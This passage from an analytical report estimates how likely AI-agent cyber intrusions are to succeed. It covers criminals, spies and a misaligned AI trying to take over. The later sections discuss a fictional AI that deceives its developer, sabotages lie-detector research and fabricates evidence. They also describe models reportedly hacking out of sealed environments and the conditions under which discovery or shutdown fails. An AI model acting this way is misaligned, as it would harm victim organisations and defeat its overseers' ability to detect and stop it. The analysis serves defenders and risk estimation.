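Both figures assume that results at different companies are independent. The results aren't independent if the agent uses the same tool everywhere, or if the 20% partly reflects doubt about how good the agent is. In each row of the table, the average chance per company is still 20%.

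| Where the 20% comes from | Any one of 20 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 20% chance at each company | 99% | 1 in 10 million |
| Even odds that the agent's chance is 38% everywhere or 2% everywhere | 67% | 1 in 32,000 |
| A 20% chance that the tool works everywhere, and otherwise it works nowhere | 20% | 20% |

Dependence between targets makes an attacker less likely to get at least one of them but more likely to get all of them. An estimator who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate the chance of success for the criminal, who needs only one target, and underestimate it for the attacker who needs them all. In the last row, the underestimate is by a factor of about two million.

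### When one failure gives the tool away

Targets can also affect each other through what defenders learn. Suppose a criminal works through a long list of companies with one tool. The agent succeeds at each company with chance P. If it fails, the failure exposes the tool with chance q, after which the tool is useless everywhere. Otherwise the agent moves on to the next company in the same position as before. Its chance of eventual success, E, is:

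E = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)E

Solving for E gives:

E = P / (P + (1 − P)q)

This has the same form as s/(s + f), with whole intrusions in place of attempts. If P is 0.2 and q is 0.1, E is 0.2/0.28, or 71%. Listing more than ten companies barely helps, because the agent already has a 69% chance of success within the first ten. If the criminal carries on after a success, the agent will breach 2.5 companies on average before a failure exposes it. An attacker who needs any ten victims from the list has a chance of 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%, which is still far better than one in ten million.

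A failure against one target can hurt the attacker's chances against others in several ways. The most familiar is that it leads to a patch, but many owners are slow to install patches, so q for a patch should be well below 1 if the criminal needs only one victim. Defenders may also recognise infrastructure, as Lockheed Martin's did in 2009 when attackers reused an internet address. Investigators can also link attacks through shared code. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of malicious software that were linked this way.

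Using the same hosted AI model is another weakness that intrusions can share. The US think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic could see the whole campaign, while each victim saw only its own part. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect providers to lose some of this visibility as attackers divide their work between them.

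Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake. If a model misreads a certain login error, every copy could lock accounts at every company that uses that login system, and defenders could write one rule to detect all of them. Lohn found in *Defense in Depth* (2019) that similarity among attackers helps defenders more than similarity among defences helps attackers. But copies of a model can vary in what they do. One agent, for example, solved different kernel-exploit tasks on different runs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to have a language model rewrite its code every hour, which would make a fixed rule less useful.

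An estimator can calculate q from the probabilities of these causes. If each failure has a 3% chance of leading to a patch that ruins the tool, a 5% chance of exposing the infrastructure and a 2% chance of alerting the model's provider, q is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 10%.

Failures can also help the attacker. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest of the group. Some of these agents crashed or ended their own runs, but with about 1,200 agents on the message board, the group could continue without them. If P started at 20% and rose by five percentage points after each failure, a criminal with q at 10% would have a 79% chance of eventual success instead of 71%.

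Losing certain agents can still hurt the whole group. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the agents' lack of useful results also contributed. An estimate that treats the 1,200 agents as interchangeable would not account for the importance of a few coordinators.

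### Many attackers against one network

Making many attempts can also help attackers against a single network. Copies of today's worms and botnets usually all succeed or all fail at a given target because they all try the same thing. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers what would happen if AI agents made every attempt different. If a network has n defences and each fails with chance p, one attempt gets through them all with chance pⁿ. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five independent attempts have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. With 20 such defences, attackers would need about 21,000 attempts for the same 0.1% chance. Each extra defence multiplies the number of attempts they need by 2.3.

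Lohn then considers attackers who learn, so that a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to beat, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. He estimates a less than 5% chance that any attacker gets through.

That is much too low, because his formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some will need far fewer, and among 100,000 attackers, they determine whether anyone gets through. We can allow for this variation by using s/(s + f) as the chance of beating each defence unnoticed. With s = 0.05 and f = 0.95 × 0.05, an attacker's chance is 51% for one defence and about one in 22,000 for all 15. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 gets through is then about 99%.

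Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Defenders would need 22 defences rather than 15 to bring the attackers' chance of success below 5%. With 15 defences, doubling the chance of noticing an attempt would cut the attackers' chance from 99% to about 1%. As Lohn acknowledges, his model also leaves out the fact that a password reset or patch made because of one attacker can stop others, which would lower their chances further.

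### When to use a tool that use may destroy

Attackers who know that a tool may not survive its first use have a reason to save it. In the model that the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev set out in *Timing of cyber conflict*, an attacker holds one way into a target's systems and decides each year whether to use it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) define two properties of the tool:

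- Stealth is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.

The attacker knows what is at stake this year, but only knows the likelihood of different stakes in later years. The best policy is to pick a threshold and use the tool whenever the stakes reach it. Let u be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain from use in such a year, and w the value today of a dollar next year. The tool's value V is then:

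V = u(G + w × Stealth × V) + (1 − u)(w × Persistence × V)

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the tool, gains G and may still have a working tool afterwards. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives:

V = uG / (1 − w × Persistence + u × w × (Persistence − Stealth))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, and w at 0.9.

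| Persistence | Stealth | Best policy | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Use it at any stakes | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Use it at any stakes | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Wait for a 3 or higher | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Wait for a 3 or higher | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Use it at any stakes | 12.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Wait for a 4 or higher | 7.7 |

An attacker should be more willing to wait when Persistence is high, because the tool will probably still work later, and more willing to use the tool early when Stealth is high, because it will probably still work after being used. Waiting also makes more sense when most of the gain comes from rare events. If the die's faces were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with the tool in the fourth row should wait for a 4 instead of a 3.

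A thief who sells stolen card numbers faces roughly the same stakes every day, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude the thief should use a tool as soon and for as long as possible. A government spy may do better to keep its best tool for a crisis. Defenders who see only clumsy attacks in quiet times therefore shouldn't assume their opponents have nothing better. Both the stakes and the tool favoured early use of Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It depended on four previously unknown flaws, so it probably had low Persistence. Its makers had also designed it carefully, and it avoided detection for 17 months.

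The evidence on Persistence is now out of date. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which other people rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two browsers over three years, which would put Persistence close to 1. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If defenders use such models to find and fix flaws, Persistence will fall. Axelrod and Iliev's model then implies that attackers will use tools sooner and at lower stakes. The model also covers the value of only one tool at a time, so it leaves out the attacker's ability to find replacements, and AI may be making replacements easier to find.

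### A criminal who needs any one victim

In the first worked estimate, a criminal has one tool and a list of 100 weakly defended companies, and wants to steal valuable data from any of them. The inputs are judgements informed by the evidence in earlier sections.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent could finish one intrusion if every error were retryable | 40% | 80% |
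| Chance that it avoids an irrecoverable error at that company | 25% | 50% |
| P, the product of the two | 10% | 40% |
| q, the chance that a failure exposes the tool | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one success | 27% | 99% |

The most important input is q. Changing only q to its high-case value raises the low-case estimate from 27% to 92%, while changing only P raises it to 69%. Extending the list from 100 companies to 1,000 has almost no effect in either case.

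An estimator should therefore find out what the criminal's intrusions have in common. If every attack runs through one hosted account and one control server, q could be near 30%. If a failure usually looks like another automated probe that nobody investigates, 1% may be reasonable. Spare tools also help the criminal. With three that defenders can't connect to each other, the chance in the low case rises from 27% to 61%.

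### A spy who needs one network for four months

A spy who wants to read the pump company's engineering files for 120 days can't move on to another victim. The agent has to get in, reach the files without a fatal crash or lockout, and then keep its access for the full 120 days while defenders receive occasional alerts. If the agent causes *a* alerts and each has a chance *e* of leading to eviction, its chance of lasting that long is (1 − *e*)ᵃ.

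| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent could reach the files if every error were retryable | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that no crash or lockout ends the intrusion | 50% | 80% |
| Alerts in 120 days | 60 | 12 |
| Chance that an alert leads to eviction | 6% | 1% |
| Chance of lasting 120 days once inside | 2.4% | 89% |
| Overall chance | 0.6% | 64% |

The 6% is the pump company's figure from the earlier example, and the 1% is for a company where few people read alerts. This input affects the result most, closely followed by the number of alerts. Changing only the 6% to 1% raises the low case from 0.6% to 14%, and changing only the number of alerts raises it to 12%. Using the high-case values for the agent's skill and care in the first two rows raises it to 1.8%. For an intrusion this long, better hacking helps the agent much less than quieter behaviour or a less attentive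 victim.

The estimator may not know how attentive the victim is. Suppose the victim is equally likely to be a company where each alert has a 1% chance of leading to eviction or one where each has an 11% chance. The average is still 6%, but the agent's chance of lasting 120 days is 27% instead of 2.4%, because it would often survive in the less attentive company. The spy can't choose how attentive its target is, so knowing who reads the alerts there could improve the estimate more than any amount of testing on a cyber range.

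An evicted spy might also return. In the high case, a second, independent try would raise the chance of success from 64% to 87%. That is probably too high, since the defenders would know what to look for and the spy would have to start its four months again.

### A misaligned AI that has to stay hidden

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. To estimate its chances of taking over by hacking, we need to know how many networks it must hold and how long it must hide. Published scenarios are vague about both.

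The most specific numbers come from *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, who calls it neither a prediction nor pure fantasy. In the story, an AI called U3 first takes control of every machine in its developer's data centres. Within months it is also running in the data centres of Israel, China and Russia, and it then acquires computing power equal to 10,000 H100s (advanced AI chips) in hidden clusters around the world. U3 has to deceive its developer throughout, so it sabotages research into lie detectors that might expose it.

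Only some of this spread involves breaking into systems. U3 gives a copy of itself to an Israeli informant and pays for the hidden clusters with money from remote jobs, trading and scams. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly describes a hypothetical AI that gains computing power over several weeks through requests that look legitimate, and uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside cloud services. The paper gives no estimate of how many systems the AI would need.

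An AI that stole all its hardware would need many more intrusions. To get 10,000 H100s, at eight per server, it would have to take over 1,250 servers, possibly each in a different network. But most networks would be of little use. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, and that an AI would also have to copy or recreate its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An AI that already controls its developer's data centres might need only a few other networks, or none.

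The estimate below uses 50 networks in the low case and 10 in the high case. It assumes that the AI can replace a lost network, but that it fails if a discovery leads people to stop it everywhere it is running. Let d be the chance that a given victim discovers the AI before it is ready, and g the chance that such a discovery leads to that response. The AI's chance of holding n networks without triggering the response is (1 − dg)ⁿ.

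| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI can get into enough networks at all | 50% | 90% |
| n, the networks it must hold | 50 | 10 |
| d, the chance that a victim discovers it in time | 40% | 10% |
| g, the chance that a discovery stops it everywhere | 50% | 1% |
| Overall chance | 1 in 140,000 | 89% |

The values of d come from Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days in espionage cases. If discovery were equally likely on every day, 40% of victims would notice an intruder within three months and 10% within about 19 days. The true values may be lower because the median excludes intrusions that nobody found. The estimate also leaves out failed attempts, which would give defenders more chances to notice the intruder.

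Even the high case is only the chance that the AI holds the networks undisturbed. The AI would still have to turn control of computers into control over people, which the estimate does not cover. The estimate also assumes that the AI has the goal of taking over and does not measure how likely that is.

The input g affects the result far more than the other inputs. Changing only g to 1% raises the low-case chance from one in 140,000 to 41%. Needing only 10 networks instead raises it to 5%, and cutting only d to 10% raises it to 4%. With g at 1% and d at 10%, the AI could hold 1,250 networks with a 29% chance of avoiding a fatal response.

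The low case treats the 50% as an independent chance at each discovery, which makes a fatal response almost certain with dozens of victims. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the world can't respond effectively, however many times it discovers the AI. The overall chance in the low case is then 25% rather than one in 140,000. Most of the uncertainty about g is probably of this second kind, because the same governments, companies and technical limits would affect the response to every discovery.

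### What discovery would cost the AI

For a discovery to stop the AI, people have to recognise that an AI is acting on its own, find out which one, decide to act, and reach every copy. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 50%, 80% and 50%, the chance that a discovery stops the AI, g, would be 10%. With the other low-case inputs unchanged, the AI's chance of success would be about 6%.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows why the first two links can be weak, since OpenAI connected its own models to the attack only about a week after they were evicted. It could then shut the models down because it controlled the computers they ran on. A model with copies in several countries would be harder to stop. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments as early as April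 2026. In both incidents the models' actions harmed other organisations, but nobody responded as a government might to an attempted takeover.

A deliberate takeover could provoke much stronger action. RAND tested this in four exercises in 2025, in which officials and analysts played senior US national security advisers. In the scenario (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*), a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. A week later, investigators attribute it to AI agents that are spreading worldwide.

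The players' response depended on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI were responsible they would want rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and they couldn't easily do both. They were willing to isolate suspect data centres whoever was responsible, but many thought the US lacked the means to respond and that stopping an AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible. The players discussed their responses without testing real shutdown systems, and the AI had already spread before anyone identified it. These discussions are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an attack on 50 networks were discovered at the tenth.

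The available responses are also damaging. Vermeer, in another RAND paper, considers three that the US could in theory carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI. A government is unlikely to try either of the first two on weak evidence. Gruetzemacher (2026) says that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is outside human control, and proposes a framework for responding. Better plans and an agreed way to trace an AI could raise g.

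A company may also hesitate. In Clymer's fictional scenario, the AI U3 estimates that cleaning its developer's systems by hand would take almost six months, which the developer would be unlikely to accept with competitors close behind. U3 also prepares false evidence that an outside attacker had manipulated it. The underlying problem is plausible, since victims often find part of an intrusion and may fix that part and move on.

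### Common mistakes

Two errors in these estimates are easy to check for. One is treating every alert as an eviction, which would reduce the spy's high case from 64% to zero because that case includes 12 alerts. The other is treating alerts as harmless because each one is unlikely to matter. If each alert has a 6% chance of leading to eviction, the spy has almost no chance of avoiding eviction after 60 alerts.

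Estimators can also count the same failure twice. Suppose an agent completes 60% of runs on an undefended range, and half of its failures come from crashing a service it needed. The 60% already includes the effect of those crashes, so multiplying it by a separate chance of avoiding fatal crashes counts them again. The first factor should be 80%, which adds back the 20% of runs lost to crashes, assuming those runs would otherwise have succeeded.

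Another mistake is to use a probability estimated for one level of loss at a different level. A 20% chance of eviction from one company's network doesn't mean a 20% chance of losing the tool, and it is an even worse estimate of the chance that investigators shut down the AI. The mistake is easy to miss because the formulas look alike.

People often choose a pessimistic value for every input to be cautious. If four unrelated inputs each have a one in ten chance of being as bad as their low values, the chance that all four are that bad is one in 10,000. The low and high cases above are the ends of a range, and the middle deserves more weight.

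### Three views of how much errors matter

Some people expect irrecoverable errors to keep long covert campaigns out of reach, and the arithmetic of repeated risk supports them. For an even chance of completing 100 steps, an intruder must average about 144 successful steps for each irrecoverable error, and a campaign against 50 networks takes that risk many times. Defenders can also learn from each intrusion they discover, and the intruder often doesn't know it was discovered. Maschmeyer (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that AI will help defence more than offence because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Errors will only prevent long campaigns if alerts are frequent and lead to eviction reasonably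 often.

The evidence of weak and slow defence is a reason to doubt that assumption. CISA's teams spent months inside organisations that had the relevant security software, and the Hugging Face agents survived thousands of failed actions. If an alert had only a 0.1% chance of leading to eviction, the spy's low case would rise from 0.6% to 24% without any improvement in the agent. CNAS supports part of this view by warning that most AI-enabled attacks won't be as visible as the one Anthropic caught. The weakness of this argument is that conditions vary so much. The water organisation in CISA's 2026 test isolated three machines within 20 minutes, and AI could help more defenders respond as quickly.

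Others think single losses hardly matter to an attacker with enough agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Sulmeyer argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on large cyber operations, and that AI agents will ease it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that many simultaneous attacks could also overwhelm responders. Lohn argued in an op-ed that layered defences could break down against adaptive attackers working at a large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

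Speed has limits, however. Lohn notes in a later paper that phishing has to wait for people to respond, files move only as fast as the network allows, and defenders can slow risky actions by requiring approval. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Making many attempts helps only if the attacker can replace what it loses and one failure doesn't expose the others.

| View | Main input in dispute | Value the view needs |
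|---|---|---|
| Errors keep long covert campaigns out of reach | Chance that an alert leads to eviction | Several per cent, with frequent alerts |
| Weak, slow defence makes most errors survivable | The same chance, and the response time | Well below 1%, or a response that comes too late |
| Numbers and speed make single losses unimportant | q for a criminal, g for a takeover | Close to zero, with plenty of substitute targets |

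The third view is strongest for the criminal, who needs only one success and can ignore failures as long as they don't expose the tool. It does not apply to a spy with a single target, whose chances depend on which of the first two views fits that company. In the takeover, using many agents makes it easier to gain control of networks but also gives defenders more chances to discover the AI, so the third view holds only if people treat each discovery as a local problem.
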